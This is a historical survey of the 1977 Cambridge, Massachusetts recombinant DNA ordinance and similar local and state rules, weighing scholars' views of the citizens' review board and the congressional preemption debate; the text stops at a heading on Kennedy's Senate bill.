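# Judgments of the Cambridge recombinant DNA ordinance and of similar local rules in other American towns

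## What Cambridge and the other towns decided

Biologists make recombinant DNA (rDNA) by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, usually to copy the result inside bacteria. In February 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became the first American city to regulate rDNA research by ordinance. A board of residents had heard scientists on both sides and advised the city council to allow most of the work to continue under extra safeguards. Other university towns considered the same question, one of them before Cambridge. Several passed their own rules, and others left the matter to the university. Historians, lawyers, biologists and officials have disagreed ever since about whether such local rules worked and whether towns should have made them at all.

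### The technique and the federal guidelines

Many bacteria carry small rings of DNA, called plasmids, outside their chromosome. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut open a plasmid with an enzyme, cut DNA from another organism with the same enzyme, and let the matching ends join. They then put the altered plasmid back into a bacterium, where it copies itself whenever the cell divides. Berger, an assistant attorney general of New York, wrote in the 1978 article *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge* that a single gene is too small to study alone, so biologists use multiplying bacteria to amplify it until its effects show. Drug companies saw another use for the technique, since bacteria with the right human gene might make insulin cheaply.

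Much of the worry arose because the usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. *Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research* (Teichmann 1983) recounts that the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg put off an experiment that would have moved genes of the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, because nobody could say what would happen if the bacterium escaped. Berger lists other conjectures of the time. A gene that was harmless in one organism might make another dangerous. An insulin-producing bacterium might settle in a person and send them into shock. Even a slightly hardier microbe might crowd out useful ones, and nobody could call it back. Nobody had seen any such harm, but in 1974 Berg and ten colleagues thought these conjectures serious enough to ask biologists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments.

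The scientists then met from February 24 to 27, 1975, at the Asilomar Conference Center in California. Their purpose, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, was to review progress and discuss how to deal with the hazards. *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that the participants concluded some experiments should still wait, while most could go ahead behind physical barriers and in bacteria unfit for life outside the laboratory. Nobody at Asilomar proposed giving a laboratory's neighbors a part in the decision.

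The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued guidelines based on this answer on June 23, 1976. The guidelines banned a few experiments outright, such as those using genes for botulinum toxin, and sorted the rest by estimated risk into four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary laboratory. P3 required controlled access and air pressure lower than outside, so that air leaked in, not out. P4, the kind of laboratory used for biological warfare research, added air locks, showers and the treatment of all waste. A second scale graded the host bacteria. One grade, EK2, was a deliberately weakened *E. coli* that rarely survived outside the laboratory. Each institution also had to set up a biohazards committee to review its experiments.

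The NIH guidelines were conditions of a grant, and the NIH could punish a violation only by stopping the money. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reported that the other federal agencies supporting rDNA work adopted the guidelines and that most companies chose to follow them. But in the summer of 1976 nobody could count on the companies to comply. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the NIH director had met about 30 industry representatives three weeks before the guidelines came out, and they hesitated to promise even voluntary compliance because they feared for their trade secrets. In any American town, a private firm could therefore legally do experiments that would put a university's grants at risk.

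### Cambridge, from the Harvard laboratory to the vote

Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory inside its existing Biological Laboratories. The city's permit process required a public meeting, so in February 1976 the university placed a notice in the classified pages of the *Cambridge Chronicle*. The notice mentioned renovation and research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but not rDNA, and few people came to the meeting. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025), a history of rDNA regulation around Boston, several Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory on safety grounds, and worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to observe the university's internal review. On June 8 the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard". A secretary noticed the story, and it reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

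Vellucci had built a career on baiting Harvard and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking, but he raised a sensible question at the hearings he called. He asked the scientists whether the work would not be safer in a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated part of the country than in a P3 laboratory in one of the nation's most crowded cities. The NIH had assigned containment levels according to the experiment, without considering how densely populated the surrounding area was.

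The council held its hearings on June 23, the day the NIH released its guidelines, and on July 7. Both drew overflow crowds. Eisendrath (1977), covering the dispute for the Associated Press, wrote that Vellucci first wanted to ban moderate- and high-risk work for two years, and that the period shrank to three months after tempers cooled. On July 7 the council voted five to four for a three-month ban and a review board.

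Reports of the time show that the moratorium covered only P3 and P4 experiments, though Scheffler writes that it halted all rDNA work in the city. One such report, *Current Opinion* (1976), came from the Boston chapter of Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group. The chapter wanted a far wider ban and complained that the council had left the existing "less dangerous" research alone, so it had no motive to understate what the council had done. Jen (1976), in *New Haven Voices No Objections To Yale P3 Lab*, likewise found that Harvard was still doing P2 experiments in November. Harvard had not yet built its P3 laboratory, so only MIT had P3 work to interrupt.

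The council extended the ban by three months in September. In January, Dalton expected the mayor to ask for three more (*Vellucci Calls For Extension Of DNA Ban*), but the council settled on 30 days, The Harvard Crimson reported. Together with the original ban, these extensions make up the "seven months of delays" described in The Economist's *One city's concern*.

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the board. In his letter to the council (Sullivan 1976), he explained why he had rejected two alternatives. He thought a board of supporters, opponents and neutrals would spend its time fighting over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of biologists, because the biologists were the ones who disagreed and he doubted he could find a knowledgeable scientist without a settled view. He appointed residents instead: a former mayor, a former councillor, a structural engineer, a hospital official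 who was also a nun, a public health nurse, a member of a neighborhood committee, a physician specializing in infectious diseases, and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught urban and environmental policy at Tufts University and later became the main chronicler of the affair. The city's health commissioner, Francis Comunale, chaired the board, bringing it to nine members. Later counts vary. The Harvard Crimson gave eight, which fits if the commissioner is left out, and a 2026 anniversary article in Cambridge Day gave seven, which does not match Sullivan's list.

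Sullivan asked the board whether the proposed P3 research might harm public health in the city, and gave it the power to hire consultants and to obtain laboratory plans and reports from the universities' committees. The board heard about 75 hours of testimony, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, and sent its report to the health commissioner on December 21, 1976. The members were willing to let P3 research proceed under the NIH guidelines if the city added some conditions. They set aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as beyond their task.

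On February 7, 1977, Mayor Vellucci moved to ban the research altogether and lost. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the council then passed the board's proposals unanimously. Vellucci voted for them but filed an affidavit saying he had done so only because his own motion had failed. According to The Harvard Crimson, the fiercest argument of the night was over who would pay for the new city committee.

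### What the ordinance required

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) survives in full. Its first provision, the broadest, required all rDNA experiments in the city to follow the NIH guidelines, whoever paid for them. The rule therefore covered private companies, closing a gap in the guidelines before any company had tried to use it in Cambridge.

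The ordinance also required each institution to write a manual of its procedures, submit it to the city for review, and train everyone who worked in the laboratory. The institution's biohazards committee had to include a technician and at least one outsider from the community, approved by the city's Health Policy Board. The institution had to confirm that its host bacteria were the intended strain and test the organisms it made for resistance to common antibiotics. It had to try in good faith to find out whether the bacteria were surviving inside its workers, by examining their intestinal flora if the means existed. It also had to report any unusual illness among them to the health commissioner. Another clause covered rats and insects.

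Two provisions limited the experiments themselves. The first banned any experiment that the NIH classed as more hazardous than P3 with an EK2 host, which in practice ruled out P4 work in Cambridge. The second required an EK2 host for every P3 experiment. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson thought the report's other safeguards were more than adequate, but he objected to this one because he did not believe that any of the other dozen NIH-funded sites had a similar rule. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor on the board, answered that the NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, in which case the rule would add a precaution with little burden on the researcher.

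The same suspicion produced a less noticed clause. The ordinance adopted the NIH guidelines and any later amendments, so stricter federal rules would apply in Cambridge automatically. But an experiment that the NIH moved to a lower level than it had in June 1976 still needed the city's approval.

A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee, made up of health officials and at least three appointees of the city manager, was to review every research proposal, visit laboratories and receive reports of violations from people who worked in them. A violator faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility. Melvin Chalfen, who became health commissioner as the ordinance took effect, believed that "no other locality in the country (or the world)" had such prohibitions.

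The city's authority to pass the ordinance came from the police power, a state's general authority to protect the health and safety of its people. The Tenth Amendment leaves that authority with the states, which pass it on to their towns. Massachusetts statutes let town health authorities remove or prevent "nuisances, sources of filth and causes of sickness", so the council placed its rules in the "Health and Housing" chapter of the city code. This legal basis helps explain the ordinance's scope. A power to protect health covers germs, drains and sick technicians, but it gives much weaker support to a judgment that people ought not to redesign living things, a question the board had left alone.

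Scheffler found that when officials in Boston and Somerville later wanted their own rules, they were unsure they had the authority to make them. A mid-1980s case about toxic chemicals made that authority clearer. Arthur D. Little, a Cambridge consulting firm, was studying the chemicals for the Department of Defense and challenged the city's ban on them. The state's highest court upheld the ban, ruling that federal law did not override stricter local health rules and that a health authority did not have to give its reasons.

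### Ann Arbor and New Haven: no ordinance

Ann Arbor, Michigan, had its debate first, and it ended differently. The University of Michigan began the review when its vice president for research appointed a hazards committee, which reported in April 1975, according to The Michigan Daily. Two professors, David Jackson and Robert Helling, wanted to do rDNA work on campus, and a second, university-wide panel called Committee B considered whether they should. It said yes in March 1976, "with some uneasiness because a risk remains, though it is small". In a passage that The Michigan Daily printed, the committee told critics who wanted to wait for better knowledge that inaction is also a kind of action, with consequences just as hard to predict. The only dissenter, the historian Shaw Livermore, argued mainly about whether people could be trusted with the power to alter life, and very little about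 accidents.

The university's governing Regents voted six to one to approve the research on May 21, a month before the NIH guidelines appeared. Porter's *Two Ways To End The World*, an alarmed article in the *Ann Arbor Sun*, put the cost of the new P3 laboratories at $306,000, most of it from the National Cancer Institute.

The critics turned to the town only after losing on campus. The first half of Eisendrath's Stars and Stripes dispatch, *Gene splicing a biological a bomb* (1977), describes Susan Wright, an untenured assistant professor of humanities, bicycling around Ann Arbor to organize meetings and petitions. Her side got a motion before the city council asking for an open debate. The mayor, Albert Wheeler, a professor of microbiology at the university, was worried about gene splicing himself but did not want a partisan fight over a complex scientific subject. He counted the votes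 informally, found that the motion would fail, and quietly tabled it. The city enacted nothing, and a university panel went on to monitor the research, according to The Michigan Daily's *'U' panel monitors DNA studies* (1977).

Scheffler credits Ann Arbor with the first municipal effort to regulate rDNA, which is right if an effort need not have produced regulation. Eisendrath attributed the contrast with Cambridge largely to the people involved. Ann Arbor had a soft-spoken professor as mayor and a junior lecturer among the critics, while Cambridge had Vellucci as mayor and, among its critics, the Nobel laureate George Wald, who could take his case to national television. That is plausible, but timing probably mattered too. Ann Arbor took up the question after the university had finished with it, whereas Cambridge's councillors heard of Harvard's laboratory while scientists there were still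 quarreling about it in public. According to Hayes, the Cambridge board took the ordinance's EK2 rule from a University of Michigan study that had recommended weakened bacteria at every level of containment.

New Haven, Connecticut, had hardly any debate and no local rules. Yale was planning a P3 laboratory much like Harvard's, and its safety committee held a public meeting in November 1976. The committee's chairman told Jen that everyone there was "very reasonable". The city's chief engineer sat on the committee and knew of no plan for the city to intervene. The lack of debate could reflect good relations between town and university, or the lack of a separate city body to ask questions.

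### Berkeley, Princeton and the rest

Berkeley, California, followed Cambridge most closely, in places word for word. Its council voted for Ordinance No. 5010 on September 13, 1977, without a dissenting vote, and the rules took effect on October 21. The text published by the City of Berkeley repeats the Cambridge clauses on EK2 hosts, antibiotic resistance, intestinal flora and unusual illnesses. Councillor Loni Hancock explained the measure on local radio soon after the vote, in *Berkeley's recombinant DNA law* (Hancock, 1977).

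The rest of Berkeley's ordinance was quite different from the borrowed clauses. Anyone doing rDNA work needed a permit from the council itself. The permit cost $100, lasted a year at most, and required a description of every organism and hazard and the names of everyone the work might endanger. City inspectors could examine the laboratory and its records. The ordinance also applied to all "hazardous biological research", including work with ordinary disease germs, because the council reasoned that the NIH guidelines did not cover private research or other dangerous work.

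In other respects Berkeley required less than Cambridge. It did not ban work above P3 with EK2, require technicians or community members on institutional committees, or create a standing city committee. The city manager was to rely for expertise in enforcing the law on the biohazards committee of the University of California, the largest institution that the law would govern. Cambridge had set up its own committee partly to avoid that kind of dependence.

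Legal sources differ on whether the town or the university acted in Princeton, New Jersey. Teichmann writes that universities at Berkeley, Princeton and Amherst adopted standards stricter than the NIH's. The Office of Technology Assessment credits the towns, listing "ordinances or resolutions" in Princeton, in Amherst, Massachusetts, and in Emeryville, a small city next to Berkeley. Berkeley's city council plainly enacted the ordinance that survives there, which supports the second account, so it seems safest to count Princeton and Amherst among the towns that followed Cambridge in binding researchers by local law. San Diego is a less certain case. The National Library of Medicine's note on its copy of the Cambridge ordinance describes San Diego as a city that "sought to regulate" university research, but it may not have passed any rule.

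Two states, Maryland and New York, also passed laws. Maryland's 1977 law made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone. In New York, the attorney general held a hearing in October 1976 and drafted a licensing bill. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it in August 1977 after universities and medical research institutions lobbied against it. A second attempt succeeded in 1978. After that, nobody in New York could do rDNA work without a state certificate, as Axelrod (1979) informed laboratories on behalf of the state health department. California's legislature considered a bill that, like Berkeley's ordinance, would have covered all hazardous biological research. Berger thought the bill confirmed scientists' worst fear, that rules for rDNA would become a precedent for regulating the rest of biology.

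Krimsky, Baeck and Bolduc surveyed the municipal and state laws in 1982. Scheffler draws on their work to discuss Emeryville, where the biotechnology company Cetus had put its rDNA laboratories because it expected regulation in Berkeley. Emeryville then passed rules too, and Cetus stayed, hoping the town would not enforce them.

The Cambridge, Berkeley and Maryland laws all extended the NIH guidelines to people who took no NIH money. Maryland added almost nothing else, Berkeley added permits, and Cambridge added a permanent committee with the power to inspect laboratories. By April 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment saw little sign of further state or local lawmaking, and little activity under the existing laws. That assessment was already out of date in Massachusetts. *Somerville Officials Debate DNA Law*, in The Harvard Crimson, reported that 200 Somerville residents filled their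 city hall that year to discuss a proposed ordinance patterned on those of Cambridge and nearby Waltham, this time with a company's laboratory in question.

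## Case studies of the citizens' board: was it competent and legitimate?

Most people who have written about the Cambridge board approve of it, but for different reasons. Some admire the fairness of its procedure, some are impressed that people with no training in molecular biology could follow the argument, and others think the board changed the outcome. These are separate claims, because a board could follow a fair procedure without understanding the science, or understand the science and still reach the decision everyone expected.

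### How the board worked

The board worked more slowly than the city council, which had held its hearings in front of television cameras and a singing audience. According to The Harvard Crimson, the 75 hours of testimony came from at least 35 people, and the members then deliberated for another 25 hours. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an article in the magazine of Science for the People, reports that the board met "biweekly" for more than four months. The word is ambiguous, but 100 hours fits two sessions a week of about three hours each, and Cambridge Day also reports that the members met twice a week.

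The witnesses ranged from NIH officials and famous advocates of the research to laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. Some sessions were open and others closed. The health commissioner, who chaired the board, gave up his vote because he saw a possible conflict of interest. All the members helped decide which questions were still unresolved. They cross-examined experts on both sides, and on November 23, 1976 they held a debate on the hazard.

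The members came to think of themselves as a court. One member compared reaching the decision to jurors wearing one another out, according to Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), a podcast episode from the Science History Institute. Scheffler found that this "citizen court" wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. Taken literally, that standard would have ended P3 research in Cambridge, because nobody could offer such proof in 1976. The board unanimously approved the work anyway, so the members seem to have decided that extra safeguards could make up for the missing certainty.

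The members set aside the "philosophical issues" but took a position on one of them. They wrote that neither knowledge for its own sake nor its possible benefits could justify a risk to the public "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks", and that such decisions must not be made "within the inner circles of the scientific establishment".

The board's report also gave a reason for leaving the decision to residents. In a passage that Scheffler quotes, the members named an "empathy factor", the worry that a ban would make the universities lose grants and good researchers. They wrote that this worry "was never an issue" in their deliberations, because so few of them had any tie to the research. This is a good argument against a panel of biologists. But the residents were not neutral, since they lived near the laboratories and would suffer from any accident. Such a panel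 might be expected to lean toward caution, so its approval of P3 work is more persuasive than the same approval from people who wanted to do the experiments.

### The favorable reading

Sheldon Krimsky made the best-known case for the board in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), his history of the rDNA controversy. In his view, the city was testing whether citizens had to defer to experts on the risks of a new technology. He thought the important thing about Cambridge was the alternative to deferring, "not the outcome". He had said much the same in 1977, in a comment printed alongside Park and Thacher's article, where he offered the board as evidence that ordinary people could understand a technical dispute and reach a sensible decision.

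Krimsky was judging a board on which he had sat. Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, a German study of how historians have told the story, points out that reviewers complained of bias when Krimsky's book came out. Scheffler also describes him as aligned with Science for the People, which had campaigned against the laboratory. But Krimsky attended the closed sessions, which few outsiders could report on. Historians need his account, but they shouldn't rely on it alone to judge his own committee.

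Park and Thacher argued more generally for lay judgment. They observed that senators and cabinet secretaries, who are not biologists either, decide scientific questions by choosing which experts to believe. Citizens, they argued, can do the same if they ask what each expert stands to gain and has done before. This argument works only up to a point, because a board member who discounted every expert with an interest would have sided with the critics in 1976, and the critics overestimated the danger. To reach the decision they did, the board members must have weighed what the scientists said as well as who was paying them.

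The same two writers also criticized the board from the left. They thought it should have asked who would profit from genetic engineering and what the new organisms might do to soil and wildlife. They doubted that other towns could copy it, because its independence depended on a city manager who happened to choose well, and its skepticism on local scientists and technicians who were willing to testify against their own institutions. Their evidence is partisan and not always careful. For example, they report that a proposal to ban P3 and P4 work indefinitely failed by six votes to five, although the council had only nine seats.

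Craig Waddell, a scholar of rhetoric who was not a member of the board, studied it in two articles published in 1989 and 1990. In the first, he distinguished rationality, in the narrow sense of technical calculation, from reasonableness, which leaves room for values and circumstances, and he defended the board's decision as reasonable. In the second, on appeals to emotion, he argued that emotion has a proper place in a decision about public risk, although scientists had complained that fear was driving the controversy. His evidence is closer to the event than most, because he transcribed a recording of the November debate. However, his conclusion is about how the board made its decision, so it doesn't establish that the board was right about the bacteria.

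In 2010 John Durant, the director of the MIT Museum, described the episode as a success for the university. In a chapter of a book about MIT's history, titled after Vellucci's order to the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", he argues that having to explain themselves to the city helped the life sciences at MIT to grow. Alyssa Botelho, in her 2019 history, gives more of the credit to Science for the People, whose criticisms of rDNA research she thinks scientists should take up again now that they can edit genes with CRISPR. An MIT official and a historian of radical science could be expected to credit different people, but both treat the public's involvement as a gain.

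The historian Luis Campos also admires the board. *From recombinant DNA to AI*, a Rice University notice about his 2026 essay on the hearings, calls the board's work one of the earliest cases of direct public involvement in governing biotechnology. In it, Campos says readers may think of artificial intelligence or the pandemic, because people weigh the prospects and risks of new technologies in familiar ways.

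Everett Mendelsohn, a historian of biology at Harvard, was less sure that the public had won anything lasting. In his 1979 lecture "Frankenstein at Harvard", he said that oversight by public bodies was replacing the universities' traditional controls on research at the same time as the research was moving into industry, where commercial rules applied.

### The skeptical reading

Barbara Culliton, who covered the dispute for *Science*, described a quarrel "between two scientific camps slugging it out in public", and skeptics have quoted her ever since. But her article reported the council's July 1976 vote for a moratorium, and the city manager did not appoint the board until August. Her description fits the hearings very well, but it doesn't describe how the board behaved.

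Rae Goodell, a communication scholar at MIT, studied the episode in a 1979 article, *Public Involvement in the DNA Controversy*. She found that Cambridge already used citizens' committees regularly. Harvard was close to approving the laboratory when the hearings began, and the universities campaigned hard, bringing eminent scientists to testify and getting James Watson and Paul Berg to write to the mayor. She concluded that the legendary Cambridge case was "a relatively familiar beast", a combination of the usual lay and scientific controls. She also noticed that people who wanted the public involved in science cited the legend as proof that it could be done, and that people who feared public meddling cited it too.

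Leber takes over much of Goodell's argument and also explains how the legend grew. In 1975, while the rDNA debate was still going on, the historian Charles Weiner began collecting material on it at MIT. Over four years he and his colleagues, Goodell among them, interviewed 122 people, gathered about 5,000 documents and recorded meetings and hearings. Weiner wanted to undermine the idea of science as "a neutral, value-free enterprise", and the Cambridge dispute suited that purpose. His team cut the videotape of the June 23 hearing into a half-hour teaching film, *Hypothetical Risk*, which opens with Vellucci presiding like a judge over the scientists. Krimsky, Susan Wright and other historians then drew on the collection for what became the standard accounts. In Leber's view, Weiner's team and the historians who used its archive turned Cambridge into a model of public participation and made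 the dispute seem bigger than it had been.

He gives four respects in which the events fell short of the legend:

- Citizens' committees were nothing new in Cambridge, and this one differed from the others chiefly in lacking the expertise its task required.
- The council had much less influence on the decision than the press and later historians suggested, because an argument inside Harvard had simply moved to City Hall with similar people making similar points.
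- The opponents were not a united movement. Science for the People had only loose contact with George Wald and Ruth Hubbard, the Harvard biologists who led the criticism, and other biologists kept quiet for fear that colleagues would think them left-wing "kooks".
- The dispute did not divide left from right. Mark Ptashne, the Harvard molecular biologist who planned the P3 laboratory, had traveled to North Vietnam in 1971 with Science for the People and lectured in Hanoi.

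The points about the opposition and about left and right are well supported, partly by Weiner's own interview with Wald. They undermine the account of a heroic people's movement but hardly weaken the case for the board, since political disagreement among its witnesses did not make it less fair. The point about committees is partly right. The board had no research biologist, but one member was a physician who specialized in infectious diseases, and the board had to judge whether laboratory bacteria might make people ill. If Cambridge routinely asked residents for advice, the board was less original than its admirers thought, but hardly less legitimate. Leber's claim about the council's influence matters most, and it depends on what one thinks would have happened otherwise.

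Leber's explanation of the legend has a weakness. He holds the archive partly responsible, but he takes much of his evidence from Goodell, who helped to build it, so both the legend and the first attempt to correct it came from the same collection. Newspapers had also made Cambridge famous before any historian wrote about it. When the board approved the research, *The Times* of London put "Frankenstein project given go-ahead in US" on its front page. Vellucci told Goodell in 1977 that reporters were never satisfied without a touch of Frankenstein, so he "played Frankenstein to the high heavens". Leber gives the press and the mayor some of the blame, but they probably deserve most of it.

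The archive may also have distorted the picture. The tapes are excellent evidence for the hearings, better than the city's official transcript, which Weiner found full of errors. But the film made from them shows the council, so people who know the affair from the film have seen the mayor ask whether everyone in the room had *E. coli* inside them, but not the residents who spent the autumn listening to testimony.

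Leber is most convincing on the contrast scholars have drawn between Cambridge and Asilomar, which neither event fits very well. Molecular biologists remember the 1975 Asilomar conference as a triumph of responsible self-regulation. In science studies, the academic study of how science is done and governed, it usually stands for secrecy and self-interest, with Cambridge as its open and democratic opposite. Yet Asilomar's 155 participants included 16 journalists, three lawyers and a medical ethicist, while the Cambridge board held some of its meetings behind closed doors. Weiner and Krimsky both faulted Asilomar for treating rDNA as a technical problem with a technical solution, but the board, which included Krimsky, confined itself to much the same problem. There was still a real difference, because Asilomar relied for its answer mainly on scientists who worked in the field, while Cambridge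 relied on people who lived near the laboratories.

### Was the procedure fair?

The board did well on fairness. It heard both sides at length and questioned technicians as well as professors, and its chairman gave up his vote. One official, not the voters, had picked the members, but they could only advise the elected council, which was free to reject their report.

The two sides, however, had unequal resources. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard molecular biologist who later won a Nobel Prize, told The Harvard Crimson that supporters of the research set up counters on the street and brought council representatives into the laboratories. Opponents campaigned too. One residents' committee wrote to the local newspaper that a nuclear accident would at least be "swift and merciful", whereas an rDNA accident might kill slowly. But the critics, as Goodell wrote, had no institution behind them, and according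 to Cambridge Day the supporters presented the more polished case. The board resembled a court in which one side had better lawyers, as is common in courts, though the long cross-examinations must have offset some of that advantage.

### Could laypeople judge the biology?

Some scientists thought the public had no business judging their work. Sidney Udenfriend, who directed the Roche Institute of Molecular Biology and sat on the NIH's rDNA advisory committee, predicted "brush fires" if communities helped decide about biohazards. He warned that non-scientists who could question one kind of research would go on to question others. Park and Thacher quoted him as an example of the attitude they opposed. His objection was about precedent at least as much as competence, and it would apply even to a town that judged the biology perfectly.

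Others pointed to the mayor. The Harvard geneticist George Church, who did rDNA research under Gilbert, recalled to The Harvard Crimson that Vellucci had "an eighth-grade education". Church nevertheless favors thorough regulation, and his main complaint is that the debate overlooked deliberate misuse. Some councillors doubted themselves. In the tapes that Distillations uses, Saundra Graham tells the hearing that something must be terribly wrong if politicians have to settle a scientific question. Another councillor, David Clem, decided he could not evaluate the scientific risk, so he examined how the NIH had written its guidelines instead. But Hubbard told Weiner she had not been much bothered that some councillors couldn't pronounce "recombinant DNA".

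These remarks all concern the mayor and the council. The board was a separate body, so Vellucci's schooling has nothing to do with how well the board did its work.

Defenders usually reply that the board's rules stayed close to the NIH's. The Harvard Crimson calls them "only slightly more stringent", and Distillations says the board essentially agreed with the federal guidelines. This shows that the members were not reckless, but not that they understood the science, because a confused panel would also have found it safest to copy the experts. The lack of any known rDNA epidemic since then doesn't show that they understood it either, since a panel that had banned the work out of ignorance could point to the same record.

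The reasons the board gave are better evidence. According to Krimsky's 1977 comment, members noticed that advocates of the research often argued from analogy or evolutionary theory, and extrapolated a long way from a few results. Some members doubted that a test under ideal conditions would predict what happened in a working laboratory. Members also considered harms that might take years to appear, whereas the NIH had concentrated on short-term ones. They asked the federal government for a national registry of rDNA workers so that epidemiologists could follow their health. Molecular biologists had not been asking such questions enough, and the board did not need training in molecular biology to ask them.

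Still, the board took its strictest technical rule, the requirement for weakened bacteria, from a University of Michigan study. The fullest description of the board's reasoning comes from Krimsky, who was among the members best prepared to follow the argument. The board as a whole found real weaknesses in the experts' case, but it is much harder to say how well each member understood that case.

### Did the board change the result?

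The answer depends on what we compare the city's intervention with. Harvard was about to approve its laboratory, and if the city had not intervened, P3 research would have gone ahead under the NIH guidelines, as it eventually did. Compared with that, the board and the moratorium delayed the scientists by about seven months and added some conditions. Goodell and Leber have this comparison in mind when they play down the city's influence.

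The board's conditions did restrict research, though. In a letter that Scheffler found, David Baltimore, the MIT virologist and Nobel laureate, complained to the university's provost that the ordinance forbade experiments that were "legal by NIH" standards. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Park and Thacher called the board's requirements "significantly stricter" than the NIH's, while The Harvard Crimson found them only slightly stricter. Both descriptions are defensible, because the board hardly changed the containment required for most experiments but considerably changed who would oversee them. Admirers tend to cite the small difference when defending the board's competence and the large one when praising its influence.

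The board's unanimous report probably helped the researchers considerably. Vellucci had first wanted a two-year ban, which Ptashne warned the councillors would stop virtually every experiment in Harvard's biochemistry department. The council settled for a narrower moratorium before the board existed, so a total ban was never certain even without a board, but the councillors had no agreed way of ending the moratorium. The report gave nervous politicians a respectable reason to allow the research, which Harvard's professors had failed to give them.

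It had less effect on the laboratory that had prompted the dispute. Leber writes that Harvard finished the facility but never used it for P3 experiments, while Distillations reports that the university never built it and turned the space into offices. Both say this was because the NIH had relaxed its guidelines by the time the laboratory could have opened, and Ptashne no longer needed it.

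## The legislative record: the patchwork complaint and the bills that failed

In the spring of 1977, many biologists worried less about the delay in Cambridge than about every other university town writing its own rules. They asked Congress for a single national standard that would override, or preempt, local rules. Congress considered the idea for two years but passed no law.

### The patchwork complaint

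Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, made the complaint in a letter to Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts on April 8, 1977. He used the letterhead of Stanford's genetics department but signed alone. He had heard that Kennedy's recombinant DNA bill would now override little or no local law. If every locality reopened the debate, Lederberg (1977) wrote, "investigators will have no way of knowing what they must do" to stay within the law. He added that people had brought issues unrelated to infection into these debates. He thought the argument had to end at some point so that everyone could get back to work.

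Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the National Cancer Institute, had co-chaired the 1973 meeting at which biologists first asked for advice about the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's note on Brown-Rezanka (1977), a document among her papers, she believed that only national standards could protect the public without burdening researchers with widely varying requirements. *Testimony/California State Legislature* (Singer, 1977), in which she explained the NIH guidelines to California legislators, suggests another reason for national standards. The NIH had deliberately set containment high and planned to review it at least once a year as evidence came in, so towns that wrote the 1976 levels into their own codes could easily fall behind.

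The complaint combined several grievances that did not all call for the same remedy. One was unequal competition. *Red Tape and DNA*, Chira's survey of the dispute for The Harvard Crimson in June 1978, reported that University of California researchers had made a discovery the year before that workers in a Harvard laboratory thought they could have pursued if the city had not stopped them. Harvard's Michael Brewer wanted scientists to be able to choose a university without comparing local regulations. The California example supports the complaint less well if the discovery was, as seems likely, the isolation of the rat insulin gene. Berger cites a report that an insulin gene project had broken the NIH's rules, and a laboratory can get ahead by ignoring a uniform rule as well as by working under a lenient one.

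Lederberg's own complaint was mainly that the safety question kept being reopened. A national law could stop that only if its preemption clause barred towns from reopening the question.

Other scientists objected chiefly to lay control. In a speech that Berger quotes, David Baltimore of MIT said that biologists were in the halls of Congress trying to stop "the first commission to be appointed to control basic research". The commission he feared was a national one, proposed in Kennedy's bill. William McGill, the president of Columbia University, was reminded of Galileo and the Inquisition. A single federal standard written by laypeople would have made the grievance about lay control worse, which helps explain why scientists who had asked for a federal law in the spring were lobbying against one by the summer.

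### The defense of local power

Lederberg conceded a good deal to the other side. He called the police powers of states and towns "jealously valued prerogatives" and proposed as a compromise that federal law govern hazards to the whole nation, while towns could still act on any special burden to their own residents. The two would have been hard to separate, since bacteria that escaped from Harvard would have reached Cambridge first and the rest of the country later, if at all. Still, on Lederberg's terms, a city could properly ask Mayor Vellucci's question about putting a P3 laboratory in a crowded city.

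Berger gave the fullest argument for public control. He wrote that scientists can estimate a risk, but the representatives of the people who bear it must decide how much is acceptable. He found support in an earlier article in which Lederberg himself had said that radiation experts could roughly estimate the deaths from a given dose, "but this was all they were competent to do".

Berger also thought the NIH was badly placed to police work it funded. Congress had faced the same problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and in 1974 had split those duties between two agencies. A case at Harvard's medical school in Boston gives his point some support. According to Chira, Charles Thomas was accused of doing experiments that required more containment than his laboratory provided, and nobody reported them until a local citizen complained to the NIH.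 The school and the NIH later concluded that he had essentially followed the guidelines but had not obtained NIH approval for the experiments.

Defenders of local rules also pointed out that no binding rule covered private companies. That was true in most of the country, but it was at least as good an argument for a federal law, and all the main bills in Congress would have covered those companies.

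Some scientists claimed that the Constitution protected research as a form of speech. Berger answered with a 1968 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a protester who had burned his draft card. The Court allowed government to restrict conduct for an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas, so long as it restricted no more than was essential. Containment rules could meet that test fairly easily. Berger added that federal officials already had far more power over science by choosing what to fund than any safety law would give them.

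### Kennedy's bill in the Senate

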